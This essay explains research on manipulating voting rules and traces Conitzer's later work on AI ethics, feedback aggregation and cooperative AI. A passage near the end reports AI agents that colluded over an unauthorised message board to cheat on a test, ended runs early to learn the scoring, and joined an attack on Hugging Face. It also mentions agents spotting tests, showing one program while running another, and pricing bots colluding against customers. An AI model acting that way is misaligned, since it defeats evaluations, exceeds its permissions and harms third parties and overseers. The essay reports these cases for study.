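Below the threshold for Copeland, maximin and the randomised cup, a coalition that can succeed can do so with every member casting the same ranking, so it only has to try each ranking once. From the threshold on, members may have to split their votes, and finding the right split can be hard. The thresholds depend on details of the rules. For example, Copeland becomes hard to manipulate at three candidates if a draw is worth no more than a loss.

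Making a candidate lose is often computationally easier than making one win. Under Borda, for example, the coalition can check, for each rival, whether the disliked candidate loses when all its members rank that rival first and the disliked candidate last. If the disliked candidate survives every check, no other votes by the coalition can make that candidate lose. This method fails for STV, where the coalition may have to keep two rivals in the race to get the disliked candidate eliminated.

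### A coalition that has to split evenly

The proof for STV uses the partition problem, the problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with the same sum. For the numbers 3, 1 and 2, the coalition has three voters with double those weights, 6, 2 and 4, who want candidate p to win. The other votes are 17 for b>p>a, 12 for a>b>p and 12 for p>a>b.

If all three members rank p first, p has 24 votes, b has 17 and a has 12. Candidate a drops out, a's votes pass to b, and b wins 29 to 24. The coalition can make p win by giving some of its votes to a. If the member with weight 6 ranks a first and p second, while the other two rank p first, a and p have 18 votes each and b has 17. Candidate b drops out, b's votes pass to p, and p wins 35 to 18.

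For this to work, both a and p must stay ahead of b in the first round. Each already has 12 votes and needs more than 5 from the coalition. All the weights are even, so each needs at least 6. The coalition has only 12, so it must split its weight exactly in half. With weights of 8, 2 and 2 no such split exists, and p cannot win. A fast method for manipulating STV would therefore also be a fast method for solving the partition problem, which is NP-hard.

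However, this kind of hardness requires very large weights. A computer can solve the partition problem by going through the numbers one at a time and keeping a list of every total it can reach. The list is never longer than the sum of the numbers plus one, so this method is fast unless the numbers have many digits. Conitzer and Walsh note that the same method finds manipulations of the veto rule when the weights are small.

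Manipulation can be hard without a coalition or weighted votes if the manipulator is uncertain about the other votes. Suppose each coalition member in the STV example is instead an outsider who votes at random, with every ranking equally likely. Then p has some chance of winning exactly when the coalition could have made p win, so it is NP-hard even to tell whether that chance is above zero. The weights are unnecessary too, because six voters who always vote alike have the same effect as one voter with weight 6. Conitzer and colleagues use this argument to show that a single ordinary voter can face an NP-hard problem with only three candidates. The argument requires large groups of voters whose votes are perfectly correlated.

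### Adding a round to make manipulation harder

Voting rules can also be redesigned to make them harder to manipulate. In 2003 Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Universal Voting Protocol Tweaks to Make Manipulation Hard*, proposed adding a pre-round to existing rules. Officials pair off the candidates, and the candidate whom more voters prefer in each pair survives. The original rule then chooses among the survivors, using the same ballots. If the officials announce the pairs before the vote, plurality, Borda, maximin and STV become NP-hard to manipulate, even for a single voter who knows every other vote.

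The proof turns a logical formula into an election. In this example, the formula is the one used earlier for games, "(x₁ or not x₂) and (not x₁ or x₂)", and the original rule is plurality. There is a candidate for each literal and each clause, plus p, whom the manipulator wants to elect. In the pre-round, x₁ faces "not x₁" and x₂ faces "not x₂". The other voters are evenly divided on both pairs, so the manipulator's ballot decides who survives. The clause candidates and p each face a dummy candidate who is sure to lose.

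In the main round, p has 10 first places and each clause candidate has 8. For each clause, four more voters rank its literals first and the clause candidate next. If neither literal survives, these four votes go to the clause candidate, who then has 12 and beats p. So the manipulator must save at least one literal from every clause, which amounts to finding a satisfying assignment. Saving x₁ and x₂ works, but saving x₁ and "not x₂" leaves the second clause with no surviving literal.

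If officials draw the pairs at random after the vote, manipulation becomes at least as hard as counting a formula's satisfying assignments. It becomes even harder (PSPACE-hard) if they alternate between drawing pairs and collecting parts of the ballots. But all these results again require the number of candidates to grow, the weakness Conitzer and Sandholm had criticised a year earlier.

### Can manipulation usually be hard?

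NP-hardness guarantees only that some elections are hard to manipulate. Conitzer and Sandholm called this worst-case hardness "a leaky barrier to manipulation at best". A rule would offer much better protection if, say, 99% of manipulable elections were hard to manipulate, but in *Nonexistence of Voting Rules That Are Usually Hard to Manipulate* (2006), they argued that no sensible rule is likely to achieve this.

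Their argument depends on a simple algorithm called Find-Two-Winners. It starts with any set of votes for the coalition's members to cast and computes the winner, c. Then, for each other candidate d, it reruns the election with every coalition member ranking d first and c last, stopping as soon as someone other than c wins. With ten candidates, this takes at most ten runs of the voting rule.

The algorithm finds every candidate the coalition can elect if two conditions hold. First, exactly two candidates can win, depending on how the coalition votes. Second, the election is weakly monotone: for any two candidates c and d, if the coalition can elect d, then c does not win when every member ranks d first and c last. Once the algorithm has found one possible winner, c, it will also find the other, d, because c loses when every member ranks d first and c last, and no third candidate can win.

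The STV example above violates both conditions. The coalition can elect any of the three candidates, including a, who wins if all its members rank a first. Although the coalition can also elect p, b wins when every member ranks p first and b last. If the algorithm starts from those votes and tries a next, it stops after finding b and a, and misses p.

Therefore, if 95% of a rule's manipulable elections meet both conditions, a fast algorithm can solve at least 95% of them. Conitzer and Sandholm argued that people should want rules to meet the conditions. If ranking a candidate higher often hurt that candidate, a vote would no longer express support. And in a large election the candidates' scores tend to spread out, so a small coalition can rarely decide which of three candidates wins.

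They tested this on eight common rules, drawing 1,000 manipulable elections at random for each setting. They assumed that the candidates have a correct ranking and that voters tend to agree with it on each pair. In the main setting, the probability of agreement on a pair was 0.6 before they discarded inconsistent rankings. With three candidates and one manipulator, the share of elections meeting the conditions approached 100% for every rule as the number of other voters grew. With completely random votes, the share still exceeded 70%. With five candidates, only STV fell clearly short. That may be partly because their test for STV was very cautious. It counted an election as a failure whenever the manipulator could change who dropped out in two or more rounds, even if this did not affect the winner.

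Procaccia and Rosenschein, in *Average-Case Tractability of Manipulation in Voting via the Fraction of Manipulators*, objected that all the experiments used one family of distributions, with very few manipulators and candidates. They replaced the simulations with a proof for scoring rules, which award points for each place in a ranking, as Borda does. If the other voters vote independently, a coalition much smaller than the square root of the number of other voters almost never affects the result, because chance differences between the candidates' scores are typically about as large as that square root. With 10,000 other voters the square root is 100, so ten manipulators would usually have no effect. A thousand could usually choose the winner among candidates with equally good prospects, but could not stop a candidate who was clearly expected to win. In most large elections, then, the coalition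 can tell from its size and the candidates' expected scores whether it will succeed.

In 2008 Lirong Xia and Conitzer extended the square-root result to a much larger class of rules. Toby Walsh ran experiments on coalitions close to the square root in size and on how long manipulation takes in practice. With a weighted coalition and the veto rule, a computer could quickly find a manipulation or rule one out, except in artificial, finely balanced elections. The STV algorithm mentioned earlier could often handle hundreds of candidates, although its worst-case time grows exponentially. It has to check two possibilities only when the voter can save a candidate from dropping out, which a single vote can rarely do.

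Working out how two voters can manipulate a Borda election is NP-hard, but a simple method finds a manipulation that uses at most one more voter than necessary. Elchanan Mossel and Miklós Rácz later strengthened the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. They proved that, for any rule that differs substantially from every non-manipulable rule, the chance that a random election is manipulable shrinks no faster than polynomially as the numbers of voters and candidates grow. Conitzer and Walsh concluded from such work that NP-hardness results need to be treated with care.

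### Ways round the 2006 result

Conitzer and Sandholm considered three ways to avoid their result. The first is to let weak candidates win occasionally. For example, officials could pick two candidates at random and elect the one whom more voters prefer. No voter can gain by lying under this rule, but in a five-candidate election, a candidate who would beat each of the others head-to-head wins only 40% of the time. Conitzer and Sandholm hoped that less randomness, combined with computational difficulty, might work better.

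The second is to let the rule do more than choose a winner. It could charge payments, as the VCG auction does, or banish every voter whose ballot could have changed the result, so that the winner no longer matters to them. Banishment removes the incentive to lie, but they proved that under any rule that responds to the votes at all, more than half the voters may have to be banished.

The third is to use a rule whose winner is hard to compute, because Find-Two-Winners has to run the rule several times. But officials need a program that finds the winner in reasonable time, and manipulators could use it too. In their later paper with Lang, they were a little more hopeful, because manipulators have to find the winner repeatedly and officials only once.

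### Limited information and rare opportunities

More recent work examines what a manipulator knows and how often manipulation is possible. In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024) trained more than 100,000 neural networks, each to act as a single strategic voter in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. Each network received its own preferences and partial information about the other voters, such as which candidate a majority preferred in each pair. The networks easily learned to exploit Borda. They gained much less against STV, although a voter with full information could manipulate it quite profitably. The most resistant rules overall were maximin and a newer rule called Split Cycle.

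This ordering does not match the worst-case complexity of manipulating each rule. Maximin is easy for a single fully informed voter to manipulate. The Nanson rule, which repeatedly removes candidates with below-average Borda scores, is NP-hard to manipulate, but the networks learned to manipulate it to their advantage under two of the three models of voters' preferences. Six candidates allow only 720 possible ballots, so the main obstacle was missing information rather than the size of the search.

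De Panafieu, Durand and Perarnau (2026), in *Super Condorcet Winners and Limit Coalitional Manipulability of IRV*, calculated how often a coalition of any size could change an STV result to one that all its members prefer. In very large elections where every ranking is equally likely, the probability is about 17% with three candidates, 50% with five and 88% with ten. For plurality with runoff, it approaches 100% with four or more candidates. STV is almost always safe from coalitions if one candidate has more than an average share of first places in the full field and in every smaller field that includes them, and almost never safe otherwise.

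These figures describe opportunities that voters could see after the election, and real voters would struggle to coordinate on such a scale. De Panafieu and colleagues also cite a 2010 experiment suggesting that the effort of working out a strategic ballot under STV can deter voters, though suitable software would spare them much of that effort.

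## How did this work lead to Conitzer's research on AI ethics and cooperative AI?

Voting rules and mechanisms start from preferences that people already have, whereas somebody has to choose an AI system's objectives. According to the biography for Conitzer's 2022 lecture *AI Agents May Cooperate Better if They Don't Resemble Us*, he had recently begun to study how to choose these objectives when the choice has "complex effects on various stakeholders". He was also studying how AI systems with different objectives could cooperate. Sandholm took little part in this work at first, so the evidence connecting it to their joint research is mainly citations and borrowed methods.

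### Moral judgments in a kidney exchange

Some patients who need a kidney have a willing donor whose kidney is incompatible with them. In a kidney exchange, such pairs trade donors, either two at a time or in longer cycles. Finding the trades that help the most patients is NP-hard if cycles of three or more pairs are allowed. In 2007 David Abraham, Avrim Blum and Sandholm published the first algorithm that could solve this problem for large exchanges. Several solutions often help the same number of patients, and the algorithm then picks one arbitrarily.

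In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Freedman, Schaich Borg, Conitzer and colleagues used people's moral judgments to break these ties. They first asked 100 online participants which patient attributes should and should not count. Participants mentioned age most often (80 for, 10 against), perhaps because the instructions gave it as an example. Health behaviour such as drinking came next (53 to 5), then general health (44 to 9).

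The researchers reduced each attribute to two values: 30 or 70 years old, one drink a month or five a day, and either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. This gives eight patient profiles and 28 pairs. Another 289 participants each decided who should get the kidney in every pair, for a total of 8,092 choices.

To turn the choices into weights, the researchers assumed that each profile has a score p and that people choose profile i over profile j with probability pᵢ/(pᵢ + pⱼ). They then estimated the scores that best fitted the data. The young, healthy, light drinker scored 1, the same patient with skin cancer 0.236, and the old, heavy drinker with skin cancer 0.003. The model therefore predicts that people will choose the first patient over the second about 81% of the time.

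The adapted algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants. Among the solutions with that many transplants, it picks the one whose patients have the highest total score. In simulations of five years of matching, the original and adapted algorithms both matched about 62% of pairs. The original treated all profiles alike, while the adapted algorithm matched the top profile nearly twice as often as the bottom one. Almost all of the difference was among pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB.

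The scores measure how reliably people prefer one patient to another, not how much more that patient's transplant matters. But the results hardly changed when the researchers kept the order of the profiles and compressed the scores into the range from 0.993 to 1. They still advised against using their weights in a real exchange, because the participants might not represent the public and had no medical advice on questions such as the outlook for someone with skin cancer in remission.

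Freedman and colleagues saw the study as a compromise between programming a computer with an ethical theory and having it learn moral rules from examples. Many people would reject whichever theory was chosen, and a rule like "minimise harm" could have disastrous results if taken literally. A system that learns only from examples may pick up people's prejudices and be unable to justify its decisions. In the study, people first decided which features should count, and the system learned only from those. Leaving out race stops the algorithm from using it directly, though subtler bias can remain. Three members of the study's team, Conitzer, the neuroscientist Jana Schaich Borg and the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, later wrote *Moral AI* (2024), a book on AI ethics for general readers.

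The study draws directly on Sandholm's work. It uses the 2007 matching algorithm, and its simulator builds on tools he had developed with John Dickerson, another member of the team. But it cites none of Sandholm and Conitzer's joint papers. It shares with them the general idea of combining many people's judgments into one decision.

### Whose feedback should train a language model?

AI companies face the same problem when they train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers from a language model, and a second model learns from their choices to score answers by how much people would prefer them. Training then pushes the language model towards answers with high scores. The standard method assumes that everyone's choices reflect one true set of scores, apart from random error. When people really disagree, the method blends their views in a way that nobody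 chose.

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that developers should choose openly how to combine people's feedback, using social choice theory. They note that some standard training methods implicitly use the Borda rule, under which each person gives an option one point for every option they rank below it. Adding a near-duplicate option can change the winner under this rule. Suppose 60 of 100 people prefer an Indian restaurant to a Chinese one, and someone lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options. If everyone prefers the ground floor to the upper floor, the Indian restaurant gets 60 × 2 = 120 points and the ground floor gets 60 × 1 + 40 × 2 = 140. The Chinese restaurant now wins, although most people still prefer the Indian one. This weakness matters especially for chatbots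 because they often produce several nearly identical answers.

People who give feedback may also exaggerate. If one person thinks an answer deserves a 3 out of 10 and two others give it a 6, the average is 5. The first person can lower it to 4, closer to the score they want, by reporting 0. The median is 6 whether they report 3 or 0. If people only want the result to be as close as possible to the score they think is right, none of them can gain by misreporting when the median is used.

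Conitzer and colleagues sketch two ways to use such rules in training. Developers could have a jury rank the answers to each question and train on the jury's combined ranking. Or they could train a model to predict how different kinds of people would rate an answer, then combine the predictions for a representative sample of the population. The second approach needs fewer people but depends on how well the model predicts the views of people who were not surveyed.

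A more basic objection is that preferences are the wrong thing to combine. People may prefer an answer out of prejudice or ignorance, and on moral questions they may have no settled preference. Conitzer and colleagues accept part of this objection. They cite research in which people became indecisive when their answers had moral consequences, and they ask whether the "true" values behind such answers "correspond to anything real in the world". They also warn that developers who can correct people's answers could use that power to get rid of inconvenient feedback.

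Their best reply is that social choice theory can combine other things, including judgments about facts. It can also treat ethical principles as the voters. People would explain their rankings by saying how well each answer satisfies the principles on a fixed list, and the system would learn to apply each principle and weigh them against one another. This lets the process take people's reasons into account, but somebody still has to write the list, and people who disagree about answers may well disagree about principles too.

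The paper cites two early papers by Conitzer and Sandholm, from 2002 and 2005, on how to find out voters' preferences efficiently. Its discussion of strategic voting relies on the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem and does not use their results on computational hardness. The paper therefore shows little influence from their joint work, even though Conitzer had written his dissertation on combining preferences.

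The proposal has attracted interest. Aaron Roth put the paper on the reading list of his autumn 2026 graduate course, *Mathematical Foundations of AI Alignment*, whose first topic includes human feedback as a form of social choice. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) covers proofs that some alignment methods violate desirable properties of a voting rule. It adds that classical social choice theory misses some distinctive features of the alignment problem.

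### Agents that others can copy, read or simulate

Well-chosen objectives for each AI system do not guarantee a good result when several systems interact. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) gives an example in which two agents each provide part of a service. Each chooses a quality from 0 to 7, and the service is only as good as the worse part. Each agent's payoff is the quality of the service, plus a bonus of 4 for the agent that chose the lower quality. If they tie, they split the bonus. If both choose 7, each gets 7 + 2 = 9. By dropping to 6, one agent gets 6 + 4 = 10. The same incentive exists at every level above 0, and the only equilibrium is for both to choose 0 and get 2 each.

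Conitzer and Oesterheld's paper is a research agenda on how AI agents might cooperate in situations like the prisoner's dilemma. Conitzer founded a lab on this subject at Carnegie Mellon in 2022. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. Defecting is better whatever the other player does, so two ordinary players will both defect. Some of the methods for avoiding this outcome would be far-fetched for people. For example, an AI agent may be playing against a copy of itself, and if it cooperates, the copy probably will too. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a good reason to cooperate, since one agent's choice does not cause the other's.

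Agents that can read each other's code have another way to cooperate. Oesterheld designed a program that cooperates with probability 1% and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies what it does. When two such programs play each other, each simulation starts another until one program cooperates without simulating, and every program in the chain then copies that move. An opponent that always defects gets 4 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.99 = 1.03 on average, less than the 3 it would get by submitting the same program, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium.

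Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, studied games in which only one player can simulate the other and has to pay to do so. In their main example, Alice is deciding whether to let an AI from a company called Bobble manage her $100,000. If the AI cooperates, it earns $50,000, which she and Bobble share equally. If Bobble has told it to defect, Bobble takes everything. For $7,000, Alice can run the AI in a test environment first and hire it only if it cooperates. The table shows the payoffs in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

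| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Trust** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Simulate first** | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |
| **Walk away** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If Alice cannot simulate Bobble, she walks away in every equilibrium. Simulation adds an equilibrium in which they usually do business. Simulating costs Alice $7,000 but saves her $100,000 whenever Bobble would have defected, so she is indifferent between simulating and trusting blindly if Bobble defects 7% of the time. Bobble gets $25,000 by cooperating and $150,000 by defecting against blind trust, so it is indifferent between the two if Alice trusts blindly one time in six and simulates the other five. On average, Alice gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000.

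If the price of a simulation fell to $1,000, Alice would still simulate five times in six, because that rate keeps Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Bobble would defect only 1% of the time, and Alice's average gain would rise to $23,750. The bad equilibrium survives at either price, because Alice won't pay for a simulation if she is convinced that Bobble will almost certainly defect.

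The example assumes that the AI cannot tell whether it is being tested, which may become harder to ensure as AI systems grow more capable. Bobble might also show Alice one program and run another.

This work clearly draws on Conitzer's earlier collaboration with Sandholm. Kovařík and colleagues list the pair's 2006 paper on commitment among the formal work closest to their own. If someone paid Alice to simulate, she would always do so, and Bobble would become the leader in a Stackelberg game. The 2023 agenda also cites three papers that both men co-wrote. One proves that finding the best equilibrium is NP-hard, and another, written with Andrew Gilpin in 2005, gives a method that can search for it. The third, from 2011, concerns markets in which donors can make their gifts to charity depend on what others give. Most of Conitzer's collaborators were new, however, and Sandholm is not among the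 seven credited in the 2022 lecture.

### Threats and collusion

An agent that can make a credible promise can also make a credible threat. Kovařík and colleagues illustrate this with the following game, in which the row player can simulate the column player.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the column player chooses Left, which is better for her in both rows, and the row player chooses Down and gets 2. With free simulation, there is a second equilibrium in which she chooses Right. He foresees this and chooses Up, because Down would leave them both with nothing, so she gets 2 and he gets 1. Being able to predict her makes him worse off in this equilibrium, even though simulation is free and optional.

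Simulation can even hurt both players. In another of their examples, two people could start a profitable business together, but one could simulate the other's choice of password and steal the proceeds. The second person foresees this and refuses to go into business. Kovařík and colleagues conclude that one should check whether simulation helps in a particular setting before introducing it. This check is computationally hard in general, but it is quick for most games written as a table of payoffs if simulation requires few resources.

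Cooperation between AI agents can also harm people outside the game. Conitzer and Oesterheld mention pricing programs that collude against customers. They add that some proposals for AI safety depend on AI systems competing with one another.

A real case occurred in July 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the AI evaluation organisation METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined how the agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board. According to Greenblatt's 2026 summary, about 1,200 agents running in separate environments used the board to help each other cheat on a test, and about 700 joined the attack. Some ended their own runs early so the others could learn how the scoring worked. Most of the activity came from a single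 model, so many of the agents were in effect working with copies of themselves.

These agents didn't need to read or simulate one another's code, since a shared place to leave messages was enough. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that researchers can ask many of the same questions in reverse, to find out how to prevent cooperation. Researchers have also begun to test such questions on real systems. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Emanuel Tewolde, a doctoral student in Conitzer's lab, describes one such test, CoopEval, which compares arrangements for getting language models to cooperate.

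### Sandholm and Conitzer together again

After Conitzer returned to Carnegie Mellon, he and Sandholm began publishing together again. In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (2023), they and their colleagues studied how a mediator can use payments to guide players towards a good equilibrium as they learn from experience.

This can be cheap. Suppose two players can each join a project or stay out. Each gets 3 if both join, a player who joins alone gets 0, and a player who stays out always gets 2. If both are used to staying out, neither wants to join alone. A mediator can promise 3 to anyone who joins alone, so that joining always brings 3. Once both players have learned to join, the mediator no longer pays anything.

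The two men's separate interests overlap in *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a paper they wrote with five others about players who forget what they once knew. An AI agent might be built to forget to protect privacy. It might also be tested in a simulation and later have to act in the real world without knowing what it did in the test, as in the Bobble example. Sandholm had a different use for forgetting. His poker programs with Noam Brown, the first to beat top professionals at no-limit Texas hold'em, discarded unimportant details of earlier play so that they could analyse the current situation in more detail.

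Forgetting can leave a game with no Nash equilibrium. In the paper's example, a footballer taking a penalty chooses left or right before the whistle, forgets her choice, and chooses again just before she kicks. The shot fails unless the two choices match. If she favours one side, the goalkeeper will jump that way, so in an equilibrium both players would have to pick each side half the time. But then her two choices would often differ, and she could raise her average payoff from 0 to 1 by choosing left both times. Nash's theorem does not apply because a player who forgets cannot coordinate her random choices.

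Tewolde and colleagues proved that even deciding whether such a game has an equilibrium, to within a small error, is probably harder than the NP-complete problems in Conitzer and Sandholm's early work. They also studied a weaker equilibrium that treats each of a player's decision points as a separate agent, choosing the best action given what the others do. One version of this equilibrium always exists, and finding it approximately is PPAD-complete, or about as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an ordinary game.

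The follow-up paper *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) studies how much a player loses by forgetting. In one of the earlier paper's examples, a driver comes to three identical exits in turn and gets 6 for taking the third and nothing otherwise. She can get 6 if she remembers how many exits she has passed. Without that memory, her best strategy is to drive on with probability 2/3 at every exit, which gives her an average of 6 × (2/3)² × (1/3), or about 0.89.

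Sandholm and Conitzer have continued to work together. *Expected Variational Inequalities* (2025) and *Learning and Computation of Φ-Equilibria at the Frontier of Tractability* (2025) both concern relaxed kinds of equilibrium that computers can find efficiently, a subject close to that of the pair's earliest work. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) returns to forgetful players and compares algorithms on a set of test problems.

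### Conitzer on the risks of AI

In a 2023 talk, also titled *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer described two booksellers on Amazon whose programs set prices automatically. One program always priced a book about flies slightly below the other seller's copy, while the other charged about 1.27 times the first seller's price. Each round of updates therefore raised both prices by roughly a quarter, until the book cost some $24 million. That did little harm, but Conitzer worried about similar interactions in electricity grids or warfare. He concluded that "aligning individual AI systems is not enough". In his Future of Life Institute profile, he says this danger is why he cares about existential risk from AI, and argues that designers can avoid it by making AI agents fundamentally unlike strategic humans.

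He has also called for ethics to be part of computer science education. In 2022 he told Carnegie Mellon University that he was generally an optimist, and that the problems of AI sometimes kept him up at night only because he thought people could solve them. The 2024 paper on social choice calls for a wide range of people to have a say in how AI systems behave. It warns that improvised methods could marginalise some groups and create conflict, but leaves the legal and political questions to later research.

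In his recent slides, *Conceptual Research on AI Safety*, Conitzer raises more basic doubts about whether researchers are thinking about alignment in the right way, and whether they move too easily between theories of superintelligence and today's language models. The slides include part of a story from his 2026 book chapter, *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* Its narrator belongs to a group of humans who are devoted to ants and risk their lives to kill an anteater. When the ants later start dying for no obvious reason, the humans don't know what to do and carry on with their tasks without being especially troubled.

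The slides also quote a forthcoming article in which he asks whether it is safe to let AI systems improve themselves. He compares asking people for feedback on a far more intelligent system's decisions to asking a dog whether its owner should move to Japan or Turkey. The dog might have a useful opinion about whether to go to the park before dinner, but it cannot understand the decision about moving, even after the move. If he is right, better methods for combining human feedback will help only with decisions people can still understand.
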